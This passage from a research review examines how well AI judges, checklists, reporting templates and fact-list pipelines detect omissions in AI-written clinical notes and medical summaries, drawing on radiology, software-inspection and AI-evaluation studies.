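The best of the eight designs seemed to perform better on notes from commercial scribes than on the constructed notes. Fox and colleagues gave it 87 commercial notes in which their audit confirmed an omission and 174 in which the audit found no errors. It flagged 29.9% of the notes with omissions and 9.8% of those without errors, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% on the constructed notes.

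This difference is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the judge noticed the omissions. The 87 notes contained 284 confirmed errors of all kinds, an average of more than three each, and the judge is much better at finding stated errors. It may have flagged a note for an invented examination, for example, without noticing the missing allergy. It gave only a score, so its output does not show which error was responsible.

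Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, because the audit could have missed omissions in the 174 supposedly clean notes. The judge's false-alarm rate is therefore at most 9.8%. The constructed notes were artificial, but they are better evidence about omissions because each flawed note differed from its complete version in only one fact.

### Right verdict, wrong omission

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* provides independent evidence from a different task, judging whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question leaves out something the patient needs to know. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, tested three models with several kinds of scoring instructions. On one dataset the ROC areas were close to chance, as described earlier. On HealthBench, a larger collection of health conversations, the best judge reached 0.66. (This excludes a checklist method whose scores were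 inflated because the answer key came from a similar procedure.)

To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians using these judges would have had to read 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

Adding examples to the prompt again made judges more likely to flag answers as incomplete. On HealthBench, Llama 3.3 with a simple three-point scale caught 4% of incomplete answers without examples and 47% with them. The researchers attribute such gains to a change in the threshold for flagging and describe the ROC areas as flat. But this judge's area rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so some of its improvement may have been real. For GPT-5 Mini with the same scale, detection rose from 39% to 57% while the area fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so examples did not reliably make the judges better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

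In the same study, judges that correctly called an answer incomplete identified the omission that worried the clinician in only 24.6% of cases. The judge's and clinician's concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that make exercise unsafe. If a program had rewritten the answer to fix what the judge cited, the clinician's warning would still have been missing.

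A language model made these comparisons, so the percentages are approximate. The judge's concern in the weightlifting example was reasonable, and the disagreement may have been about what an answer should include. Chatbot answers have no transcript that could settle this. Still, a detection rate that counts every correct "incomplete" verdict as a success will overstate how often a judge finds the omission that matters.

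The Johns Hopkins study did not test stated errors, so it cannot show whether omissions are harder for judges to catch. Fox and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies on this question. Dahlberg and colleagues altered clinical notes in three languages and found that an AI judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to changed content. Hussain and colleagues, who studied mental-health chatbots, found the reverse, with higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations.

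F1 depends on how common an error is, so that result does not necessarily mean the judges were better at spotting omissions. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers and detects 60% of errors of either kind, with a 20% false-alarm rate. If 500 answers contain an omission, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 false ones, for an F1 of 67%. If only 100 contain a hallucination, it makes 60 correct flags and 180 false ones, for an F1 of 35%. The F1 for omissions is almost twice as high only because they are more common in this example.

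## What happens when reviewers are given a checklist

Checklists have had mixed results in trials with radiologists, students and software inspectors. Some helped, several made no measurable difference, and one hospital training programme recorded more missed findings after introducing a checklist. The reason to expect a benefit is that reviewers may overlook omissions because nothing reminds them of the missing item, and naming a cause helped in the fault-tree experiments.

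The checklists in these trials are general, so a reader uses the same one for every image or document. They guide a search, unlike surgical safety checklists, which give steps for a team to carry out.

### Experienced readers

Radiologists who described their search aloud had been less prone to satisfaction of search. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) suspected that those readers had made up informal checklists to help them talk. They tested a formal checklist by asking 20 radiologists to read 57 chest films, half of which showed a real abnormality. Each radiologist read the films once with an added nodule and once without, using the checklist both times.

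The nodule no longer detectably affected how well the radiologists found the other abnormalities. But their average ROC area was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the earlier readers, who had described their search of the same films aloud (p < 0.001). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending a checklist to counter satisfaction of search.

Neither group read the films in silence without a checklist, so the comparison shows that the checklist was worse than talking, but not that it was worse than doing neither. The satisfaction-of-search effect may be missing because the checklist made readers worse at films without a nodule, so its absence is less reassuring than it seems.

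Berbaum and colleagues suggest that talking worked better because readers could search in their own order, while the checklist imposed a different one. Readers also had to look away from the image to use the checklist. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* tested a spoken checklist, which let readers keep looking at the image. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images, again with and without an added nodule. The nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001), as it had in the 2015 experiment without a checklist.

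A checklist can prompt a radiologist to examine the ribs, but it doesn't specify how certain to be before reporting a fracture. Because every radiologist in this experiment used the checklist, the experiment could show whether the nodule still had an effect, but not whether the checklist helped them find more abnormalities overall.

### Students with a detailed list

Medical students do not yet have a search routine that a checklist could disrupt. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) randomly assigned 40 students at Maastricht University to read chest films with or without a checklist. All first attended a 15-minute lecture on the relevant abnormalities, then had an hour to examine 18 films and type a description of anything abnormal.

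The checklist guided students through the chest area by area, ending with the lungs. For each area, it listed pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. The part on the spine and ribs, for example, included fractures and scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine.

| | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found on 13 films with several | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| Abnormalities found on 3 films with only one | 27.5% | 25.0% |
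| Normal films correctly called normal (2 films) | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The 13 films contained 37 abnormalities, so a student with the checklist found about three more than one without it. Of the three differences, only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The study can't show that checklists are useless for films with a single abnormality, because it included only three such films.

The study also can't rule out that the checklist lowered the students' threshold for reporting an abnormality. Students earned points for the abnormalities they found and lost none for false reports. Both groups called the two normal films abnormal about two thirds of the time, which gives no sign that the checklist caused more false alarms, but two films are a weak test.

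Kok and colleagues did not record how students used the list. Some may have followed it as they searched, while others may have read the film in their own way and then used the list to check their answer. The difference may matter because, in a study of heart and lung diagnosis by Sibbald and colleagues, which Kok and colleagues cite, checking a diagnosis against a list improved accuracy only if people could re-examine the diagnostic information.

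Thirteen of the 20 students with the list said it helped them remember what to look for. Seven said it was incomplete, and some of them worried it might mislead them. For instance, a reader prompted to look for rib fractures might forget other diseases of the ribs.

### Reporting templates in hospitals

In hospitals, a radiologist's checklist is often a reporting template with a heading or a line of text for each thing the report should cover. In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don’t Teach*, Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012) gave two training programmes for radiologists a template for facial CT scans and counted the scans on which a supervisor later had to add an important finding the trainee had missed.

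| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that used the template | 84.7% | 2.7% |
| Scans with missed findings in the year before | 15.7% of 813 | 16.5% of 659 |
| Scans with missed findings afterwards | 27.2% of 404 | 20.6% of 189 |
| Scans with missed findings afterwards, template not used | 21% of 62 | 18.5% of 184 |

Programme A required the template, and its share of scans with missed findings rose by 11.5 percentage points (p < 0.01). Half of the 18 trainees who answered a survey said the template hindered their search.

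The study compared a full year with the five or six months that followed, so the template is only one possible cause of the increase. The later trainees may have been less experienced, or their supervisors may have corrected reports more carefully. Programme B is a rough control because its trainees hardly used the template. Its rate also rose, by 4.1 points, though that increase is small enough to be chance. Subtracting it from the increase in programme A leaves about 7 points. By my calculation, the 95% interval is from just below zero to about 16 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but the evidence of harm is weak.

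Comparing reports with and without the template also doesn't show whether it helps. In programme A, trainees missed findings on about 28% of the scans they reported with the template and 21% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In programme B, the percentages imply that all five reports written with the template had a missed finding. Perhaps trainees chose the template for complicated scans, which had more findings to miss.

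Other templates have done better. Three of the same researchers, Lin, Powell and Kagetsu, later studied one for CT scans of the neck (2014). *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) cites that study as evidence that templates can reduce missed findings. Radiology Business reports that Johnson and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic found that a template halved the rate of revisions to trainees' reports on CT scans of blood vessels in the head and neck. However, supervisors may revise a report for reasons other than a missed finding.

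A template can also save time without improving detection. In *Effect of standardized reporting template on turnaround times*, Mehta, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied trainees' preliminary readings of MRI scans for suspected compression of the spinal cord or the nerves below it. With the template, readings were ready in 47 minutes instead of 54, but detection rates did not change (Radiology Business, *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times*). The trainees already knew they were looking for compression, so a reminder to look for it would have added little.

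Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Errors in oncology CT*, found no significant link between templates and errors in 134 cancer CT reports, 92 of which (69%) were written with a template. This result is hard to interpret because the reports came from a database of known discrepancies. The 69% share would suggest that templates helped if radiologists used them for 90% of all cancer scans, but the opposite if they used them for only half.

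The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* found 63 studies but could not combine their results because the studies differed too much. Some measured something other than detection. In one on pancreatic cancer, for example, a template reduced the number of tumour and blood-vessel features missing from reports. A radiologist can see such a feature and still leave it out of the report. Templates may be good at preventing that kind of omission even if they do not help anyone notice a tumour.

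### A complete form with three findings missing

Bink and colleagues' own study shows that a report can be complete even when the search was far from complete. A neuroradiologist with 15 years' experience filled in a detailed form for 60 brain MRI scans from patients with newly diagnosed tumours. The researchers then compared the forms with the ordinary reports other radiologists had written when the patients were first scanned.

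The forms contained much more information than the ordinary reports, of which 60% did not mention the blood vessels and 85% did not mention brain volume. Many of these gaps may have been harmless, since radiologists often do not describe what looks normal.

But the forms also lacked three important findings that the ordinary reports contained: an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), a small stroke, and a second tumour, about 4.5 millimetres across, on the nerve that serves hearing and balance. The reader missed these findings despite filling in the form's entries for blood vessels, the number and location of tumours, and changes on diffusion imaging, the type of MRI on which the stroke was visible.

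The comparison put the form at a disadvantage. One person completed it without any clinical information, whereas a trainee and a consultant had worked on each ordinary report. The researchers also made the comparison to find weaknesses in the form. So the study cannot show that the form caused the misses, but it shows that an entry for blood vessels doesn't guarantee that an experienced reader will find an aneurysm.

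Bink and colleagues report that the form changed how the neuroradiologist looked at the scans. Completing it was an extra task that could interfere with the reader's usual routine, and a reader might feel that the work was done once the form was filled in. They suggest completing the form and then looking at the scans again for anything it did not cover.

A template can also draw the radiologist's attention away from the image. Francis (2019), in *Structured reporting*, says this may increase missed findings, although he also thinks that working through a checklist can reduce missed diagnoses. He also warns about text that the template fills in automatically. If the radiologist forgets to delete it, the report may include "no gallstones" for a patient whose gallbladder has been removed.

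Default text of this kind turns an omission into a false statement. If an AI scribe's template began with "no known allergies" and the scribe missed the patient's mention of an allergy, the note would look complete but be wrong.

### A checklist alongside AI

Checklists might also help people review an AI system's suggestions. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and often give a first opinion on them. They examined five sets of bone and joint X-rays with feedback from an AI system, including a heat map of the areas it had focused on. They then examined the same five sets again with the AI feedback and a checklist, which covered bones, joints, soft tissues, normal variants and the AI's output.

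The radiographers gave 51 correct diagnoses out of 70 before they had the checklist and 47 out of 70 with it. Three did worse, 11 got the same score and nobody improved. Neither this change nor the change in their confidence was statistically significant. Because everyone used the checklist on the second reading, the study can't separate the checklist's effect from the effect of looking again.

The researchers hoped that a checklist would stop people from relying too heavily on AI, but they included only cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly. Its accuracy on the full set of test images was 57.1%. A radiographer who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 100%, so the trial could not show whether the checklist helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, including the fractures it misses. Testing that would require cases in which the AI is wrong, as in the mammography experiment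 by Alberdi and colleagues.

### Answering for every item

Laboratory experiments make it easier to see which part of a checklist is effective. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, designed a search task to imitate a common problem in radiology. A radiologist looking for pneumonia should also report an unexpected sign of cancer, but may miss it.

In their task, people memorised photographs of three particular objects, such as a certain rabbit, and the names of three categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of everyday objects for any of the six. They missed 27% of the objects from the categories but only 9% of the particular objects. When category objects were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them.

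In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tried three ways to reduce these misses. The first was a reminder after every ten searches, in which people saw a display with one object in a red box and said whether it was a target. The boxed object was usually from one of their categories.

People missed about 30% of category objects overall, and no fewer during the part of the experiment that contained reminders. In a version with just one category to remember, they still missed 26%. Yet they correctly recognised 98% of the category objects in red boxes, so they missed objects because they failed to notice them while searching, not because they had forgotten what to look for.

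Next, the researchers asked people whether each display contained any of the particular objects and then, with the display still in view, whether it contained anything from the categories. People missed 35% of the category objects. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and only about one second on the second. Most people searched only briefly for a category object if they had not already come across one.

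Finally, the researchers put a list of all six targets beside the display. People had to click "yes" or "no" for each target before they could move on.

| Method | Category objects missed |
|---|---|
| Occasional reminders, three categories | 30% |
| Occasional reminders, one category | 26% |
| One question about all the categories together | 35% |
| A yes-or-no answer for every target | 18% |

Part of this improvement may come from a change in the displays. The researchers put a category object in 18% of the displays in the checklist experiment, compared with 10% in the earlier ones. Such objects are easier to find when they are common. In the 2017 experiments, the miss rate fell from about 37% to 23% when category objects went from a fifth of all targets to half. Each experiment also used a different group of only 11 or 12 people.

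Still, the contrast between the second and third methods suggests that it matters how specific the question is. A reviewer who checks a document for false statements and then asks "is anything else missing?" can likewise answer no after a glance.

The full list was slow, at about 8.5 seconds per display, partly because it took seven mouse clicks. Nartker and colleagues point out that radiologists would refuse to answer separately for every possible finding in a lung or an abdomen, because there are too many. The list also did not remove satisfaction of search. People missed 1.3% of the particular objects when the display had one and 4.5% when it had two.

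### Different tasks for different inspectors

Software engineers have run similar trials on written documents, which are closer to most AI output than X-rays are. In a software inspection, people read a specification, design or program to find its defects before anyone relies on it. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes three ways to read. In ad hoc reading, inspectors follow their own interests and experience. In checklist-based reading, they work through a list of quality criteria. In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as a designer, a tester or an end user.

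In an influential experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995) compared ad hoc reading and a general checklist with "scenarios", which give each inspector a specific procedure for finding particular kinds of fault. Inspectors with the checklist did no better than those who read without guidance, while those with scenarios found more faults than either group. Porter and Votta later repeated the comparison with professional inspectors in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. They argue that ad hoc reading and checklists are both weak because they leave everyone to search unsystematically.

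A scenario can expose an omission by making the inspector use the document. For example, a specification for an online shop might not say what should happen when a payment fails. An inspector whose checklist asks "are the requirements complete?" may read several pages of sensible requirements and answer yes, but one who has to write a test for every possible outcome of a purchase will get stuck at the failed payment, because the specification doesn't say what the correct result is.

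Later studies mostly favour this approach. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments in which perspective-based reading beat checklists or other methods. They include one by Miller and colleagues with 50 trained students and another by Basili and colleagues with professional developers.

Not every study finds that checklists help. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between checklist and ad hoc reading in defects found, false alarms or effort when inspectors worked through shared software instead of meeting in person. It cites Lanubile and Visaggio, who found no difference between the same two methods for requirements documents. It also cites an experiment on software design diagrams in which inspectors found 70% of defects with a checklist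 and 69% with perspective-based reading, though the checklist took longer.

These comparisons count defects of all kinds, including contradictions between requirements, which an inspector can find on the page. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that inspectors found more missing requirements.

### Why the results differ

Experience explains some of the disagreement. The students at Maastricht had little routine of their own, so a list gave them one. The experienced readers in the 2006 study may have abandoned a better routine to follow the list. But experience cannot explain all of the disagreement, because trainees did well with some templates and badly with others, and professional developers benefited from perspective-based reading.

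An expert could avoid the conflict by reading as usual first and then using the list. Sibbald's result supports this, provided that the reader can return to the evidence. The trial of the checklist alongside AI used that order, with the X-rays still available, and found no benefit. But it had only five cases, and its radiographers had an average of 20 years' experience, so it is weak evidence against the idea. A better trial would give one group the list from the start and another the same list after a first reading, with equal total time.

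The content of the list seems to matter at least as much. "Blood vessels" reminds a neuroradiologist of a familiar topic, whereas "aneurysm of the artery at the front of the brain?" names something to find. Bink and colleagues propose adding specific questions about aneurysms and strokes to their form for this reason. The successful list at Maastricht named commonly missed diagnoses, and the laboratory list worked when people had to answer for each target separately. However, specific items lengthen the list and may draw attention away from whatever it does not name.

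A hurried clinician can also tick even a specific item, such as "allergies", without looking. The Maastricht students, by contrast, had to describe what they found, and a tester has to write a test. Someone reviewing an AI scribe's note could similarly be required to copy the patient's answer about allergies from the transcript and mark where the note records it. This would take longer than ticking a box, but the reviewer would have to go back to the source. None of these trials tested such a requirement.

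## Listing what should be there, then checking each item

A fact list is an itemised list of what the output should contain, drawn up from the source. It can include clindamycin, whereas a general checklist can only include a broader item such as allergies, because whoever wrote it had not heard the consultation. With a fact list, the reviewer can replace the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed checks, each on whether one named fact is present or absent.

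In the example of the five medicines, a reviewer with a record naming all five would not have had to think of warfarin unprompted. A fact list does the same for a clinical note. Fox and colleagues found that using one caught some of the omissions their AI judges had missed, though their best method still missed more than six in ten of the notes with an omission.

### Counting omissions one fact at a time

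Researchers were already looking for false statements in summaries by using software to split each summary into single facts and check each fact against a trusted source. This method cannot reveal an omission because it checks only the facts that are in the summary.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the source, a conversation between a doctor and a patient. A language model lists the facts in the conversation, then marks each one as present in the summary or omitted. Each omitted fact carries a penalty of 1 if critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise, and the summary's score is the sum of these penalties.

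One example is a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness. The summary left out her low haemoglobin (worth 1), her slightly reduced heart function (worth 0.5), and three facts worth 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the absence of breathlessness. The omissions total 1.8, and more than half comes from the haemoglobin.

The same trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease. The software therefore also drafts a list of possible diagnoses and groups the facts that point to the same underlying process. The only fact in a group can have a penalty of 1, while three facts that all suggest inflammation can each have a penalty of one third. The software uses the higher of this penalty and the ordinary importance penalty.

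Three doctors checked 330 of the software's judgements. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the software's importance grades already filled in and only had to change those they disagreed with.

Schumacher and colleagues used the score to compare language models that write summaries. A clinic instead needs to decide whether a particular note should go back to a clinician.

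### A missing allergy, stage by stage

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that makes this decision. The best of their eight judge designs had passed the note with the deleted clindamycin allergy three times. That note shows how the pipeline works.

| Stage | What the model sees | What happens to the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | the transcript | It goes on the fact list, with a supporting quotation |
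| Audit | the transcript and the list | It stays on the list, graded critical |
| Check | the note and the list, without the grades | The model judges it absent |
| Second look | the note and the facts judged absent | It remains absent |
| Decide | no model; software applies a rule | The software flags the note and names the allergy |

The model that extracts the facts must not see the note, or it might list only what the note contains. Before each call, the software searches the prompt for passages from the note and stops if it finds one. The model listed an average of 39.2 facts per consultation. The audit removed duplicates, unsupported facts and details that nobody would expect in a note, leaving an average of 37.6.

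The audit grades each remaining fact by what could happen if the note got it wrong. A fact is critical if the error could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk, and the rubric gives an omitted drug allergy as an example. The checking model doesn't see these grades, so they can't lead it to search more thoroughly for some facts than for others.

The checking model must mark whether the note captures each numbered fact fully, partly or not at all. If it skips a fact, the software prompts it again for that one. The second look can overturn an "absent" verdict only by quoting words that the software can find in the note. It overturned 79 of the 299 absences it re-examined, but these corrections made no measurable difference to how many flawed notes the pipeline found.

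A cheaper two-stage version extracts the list, then directly marks each item as present or absent. On the 47 consultations the researchers had set aside, its paired discrimination for omissions averaged 0.786 over three runs. The best of the eight judge designs scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same notes.

### Having the list and answering for each item

Unlike an ordinary judge, the two-stage version has a list and must give an answer for every item on it. To test the effect of the list alone, Fox and colleagues gave the completeness judge the audited fact list but still asked it for a single score out of 10.

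| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| One score, no list | 0.570 |
| One score, with the list | 0.634 |
| One score, no list, high reasoning | 0.670 |
| One score, with the list, high reasoning | 0.699 |
| A present-or-absent answer for every fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone added 0.064 of the total 0.216 gain, or about a third, and Fox and colleagues attribute the rest to the closed answers. The split is approximate because each result with the list comes from a single run, and the judge's results without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 across runs. The judge's prompt also used the audited list, whereas the two-stage version used a slightly longer, unaudited one.

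Even with the list, the judge gave the 198 notes only four different scores, so one missing fact may not change a note's score. More reasoning helped, but the judge with both the list and high reasoning still scored 0.09 below the closed checks. It also cost about three times as much per note as the checking stage.

Splitting the judgement into parts is not enough if each part is still an open question. G-Eval, a judge that scores several general qualities in turn, reached only 0.568 for omissions on the full test. A deliberately naive method that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817 on the same notes when the researchers used the share of facts covered as the score.

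*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested AI judges on reports, some of which lacked a finding. When asked for a free-form verdict, three Claude models passed between 75% and 100% of the reports with a missing finding. When given six hand-written checks, the judge caught every flaw and passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. The form of the answer made little difference, since the judge did this whether the checks were yes-or-no questions, a single paragraph to judge as a whole, or items to score from 1 to 5.

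The free-form prompt had not asked for completeness, so this comparison exaggerates what the checks add to a judge that is already looking for omissions. But it shows that a judge does not always need to give a separate answer for each item. The length of the list may explain the difference, since a model can probably weigh six requirements in one judgement more easily than 38 facts.

### Turning 38 answers into one decision

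The simplest rule, flagging a note if any listed fact is absent, fails because small error rates accumulate. If the checker finds each fact in a complete note 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will find all 39 facts in only about 30% of complete notes (0.97³⁹) and flag the other 70%. With the two-stage version, this rule flagged 72.3% of complete notes.

Model-written checklists had the same problem in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Judges using them passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports when a report had to pass every check. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate to within 2 percentage points.

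Averaging the answers avoids this but makes an omission hard to detect. If a note should contain 38 facts, losing one lowers its coverage by 1/38, or about 0.026. In the three-stage pipeline, complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with a planted omission averaged 0.929. Other absences had already lowered the complete notes' coverage by 0.047, nearly twice the 0.024 lost to a planted omission.

Suppose a list has 10 critical facts, 20 supporting ones and 8 peripheral ones. Note A omits only the clindamycin allergy, while Note B omits three supporting facts, including the patient's occupation.

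| | Note A: allergy missing | Note B: three supporting facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts present | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| Share present, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| Any critical fact absent? | yes | no |

The more dangerous note does better on both averages, even though the second uses the weights Fox and colleagues chose to make critical facts count more. Their final rule uses the individual answers instead and flags a note if any critical fact is absent.

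On held-out notes, this rule flagged 20.6% of those with an omission and 2.1% of the complete ones. Averaging the same answers, with the threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate, caught only 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule therefore found 2.7 times as many without extra model calls.

The researchers devised the rule after seeing these results, so its performance on other notes is better evidence. On the full test, the rule flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It caught 27.8% of the omissions that had not been used to devise it, so the result does not depend on the notes that were.

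The rule depends heavily on the severity grades. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the rule also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

The grades are debatable. Without seeing the software's grades, the physician author graded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule and called only one critical. After reading the software's reasons, the physician accepted six. All ten were at least supporting, so a flag usually points to something a clinician would want in the note, though not always to a danger.

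### One call that makes its own list

The second method puts the whole procedure into a single prompt, the one from GEPA's earlier search, and gives the model room to reason.

The judge scores each note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. That threshold would normally be far too strict, but with this prompt the judge gave a 10 to at least 45 of the 47 complete notes in each of three runs. On the full test, Fox and colleagues flagged a note if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

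| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, stated errors | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the flag contains | the missing fact, its grade and a quotation | a score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

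In the earlier example of a clinic where 30 of 100 notes have an omission, the single prompt would flag about 15 notes, about 11 of them correctly. The pipeline would flag about 9, about 7 of them correctly. A clinician who gets a flag from the pipeline can check a specific item, such as whether the note records the clindamycin allergy. With the single prompt, the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript, because the flag uses only the score, even though the prompt also asks the model to list what is missing.

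One run of the single prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but the three runs that produced the 36.9% figure would cost about 14 cents, nearly a third of the pipeline's price. One run may be enough, since single runs detected between 38.6% and 41.0% of notes with an omission, with false-alarm rates from 6.2% to 9.8%. The pipeline also gets cheaper when a service checks several notes from the same consultation, because the fact list can be reused. At about four notes per consultation, it costs 14 cents a note.

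The pipeline is poor at finding false statements. An invented symptom doesn't remove any listed fact, so coverage stays the same. A clinic that used the pipeline would need a separate judge for false statements, whereas the single prompt handles both those and omissions.

Making a list may not be what helps the single prompt. With the same reasoning budget, the ordinary completeness prompt had almost identical paired discrimination, 0.670 against 0.669 for the listing prompt. The listing prompt's demonstrated advantage is that complete notes score exactly 10, which gives a clinic a usable threshold. Nobody has tested whether the ordinary prompt also provides one.

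The two methods often catch different notes. The single prompt flagged at least one flawed note in 77 of the 112 consultations, and adding the pipeline raised this to 84. The researchers did not report how many complete notes the combination would flag.

### The right fact in the wrong place

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but remains elsewhere in the note, as when only the treatment plan still mentions the clindamycin allergy. The pipeline's rule flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), barely above its false-alarm rate.

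The instructions partly explain this, because a checker that finds clindamycin in the treatment plan is following them when it answers "present". The two-stage checker is instructed to count a fact as captured even if it is recorded in an unexpected section. In the single prompt, the judge is instructed not to penalise a note for recording a fact once instead of every time it came up.

Asking a more specific question might work, such as whether the allergy list includes clindamycin rather than whether the note does. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately for this reason, but have not tested it. Such a check would require specifying where each fact belongs, and it would falsely flag notes that are just organised differently.

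### Thresholds that did not transfer

All these rates come from the constructed notes. The methods performed differently on the 261 commercial notes that the researchers had also given to the best of the eight judges.

| | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% |

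Detection rose, but false alarms rose about seven- to eightfold. The pipeline checked almost the same number of facts per note as before but found an average of 2.0 absent per note instead of 1.1. These false-alarm rates are upper limits, as they were for the ordinary judge.

The single prompt's threshold failed because only 55.8% of the notes without a confirmed error scored 10. Lowering the threshold to 8 reduced false alarms to an acceptable level, and the prompt still detected slightly more than the best of the eight judges, with about half as many false alarms. However, the researchers chose this threshold using the same notes they tested it on. They did not adjust the pipeline's rule, so they have not shown a setting that keeps its false alarms below 10% on real notes.

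A clinic would have to set its own threshold using notes it knows are complete. One threshold may not suit every scribe, because the single prompt's false-alarm rate at the original threshold ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

The pipeline's flags did better on content. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named a fact that matched an omission from the audit. Software matched the facts by comparing words, so this rate of about three in four is rough.

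### A test that resembles the method

The researchers built their test from lists of the facts in each transcript, and the pipeline also works from such lists. The pipeline used the same model to extract the facts as the researchers did, and the model that audited those facts had helped to verify the test's deletions. The pipeline may therefore have done well because it was recreating the lists used to build the test.

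Fox and colleagues reply that the naive recipe used separate prompts and took its facts from a different model, yet scored 0.801 on the set-aside notes, as high as the best run of the two-stage version. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on sharing a model or a prompt. But the recipe also works from a list of facts, so we cannot conclude from its score that lists would do as well on a test built differently.

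They also note that their extraction method recovered almost all the facts that people had listed for a set of consultations. That makes the extracted lists credible, though the team wrote both the consultations and the original lists.

Their other evidence comes from ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician author, who did not know which method had given which verdict, sided with the pipeline all ten times. In six of these cases, the researchers had deleted the disputed fact, so the physician was mostly confirming that the deletions had worked. In the other four, the ordinary judge had flagged a note or the pipeline had raised a false alarm.

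The commercial notes provide the most useful evidence here because nobody had planted their omissions. On these notes, the pipeline usually flagged the right missing fact, which would be unlikely if it had only learned the quirks of the test. But its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% on the constructed notes to 22.4% on the commercial ones, as one would expect if the constructed notes suited it unusually well. Listing facts probably helps, but the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain because independent clinicians have not yet labeled a set of omissions to measure it against.

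### Scoring research answers and helping clinicians

Itemised checks can also make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) uses AI judges to score answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Each question has a fixed checklist of what an answer must mention and must avoid. Replacing free-form scores with these checklists raised the correlation between different judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. Judges using the same checklist can still agree on a wrong verdict, and the project has not yet compared their scores with those of human experts.

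Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, showed clinicians the results of such checks. Their software rates every sentence in the source for importance and for whether the AI summary covers it. It then highlights, in the source, the sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

The software sets its two thresholds using documents from the place where it will run, with known omissions, aiming to leave no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted in the average document, with 95% confidence. Bedi and colleagues set both thresholds together because a sentence must pass both, and adding a second threshold later could hide omissions that the first had let through. Using local documents addresses the problem of thresholds that do not transfer, but only if later documents resemble the ones used to set them. The guarantee also applies to omissions as another language model labelled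 them, and that model agreed with clinicians somewhat less than the clinicians agreed with one another.

In consultation transcripts, the software highlighted 29% of the sentences and found 89% of the omissions. About a third of the highlighted sentences were omissions, according to the model's labels. In long hospital records, it highlighted about 236 sentences per document, or two thirds of the source, which is a long list for a busy clinician.

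In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source but no highlighting found 50.4% of the omissions. With the software's highlighting, they found 60.3%, and the reviews took no longer. Coverage rose further, to 79.0%, apparently because it also counts omissions that the software highlighted but the clinicians did not report. The clinicians may have overlooked some highlighted sentences, or read them and decided that the summary did not need them.

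## How to find out what the list itself lacks

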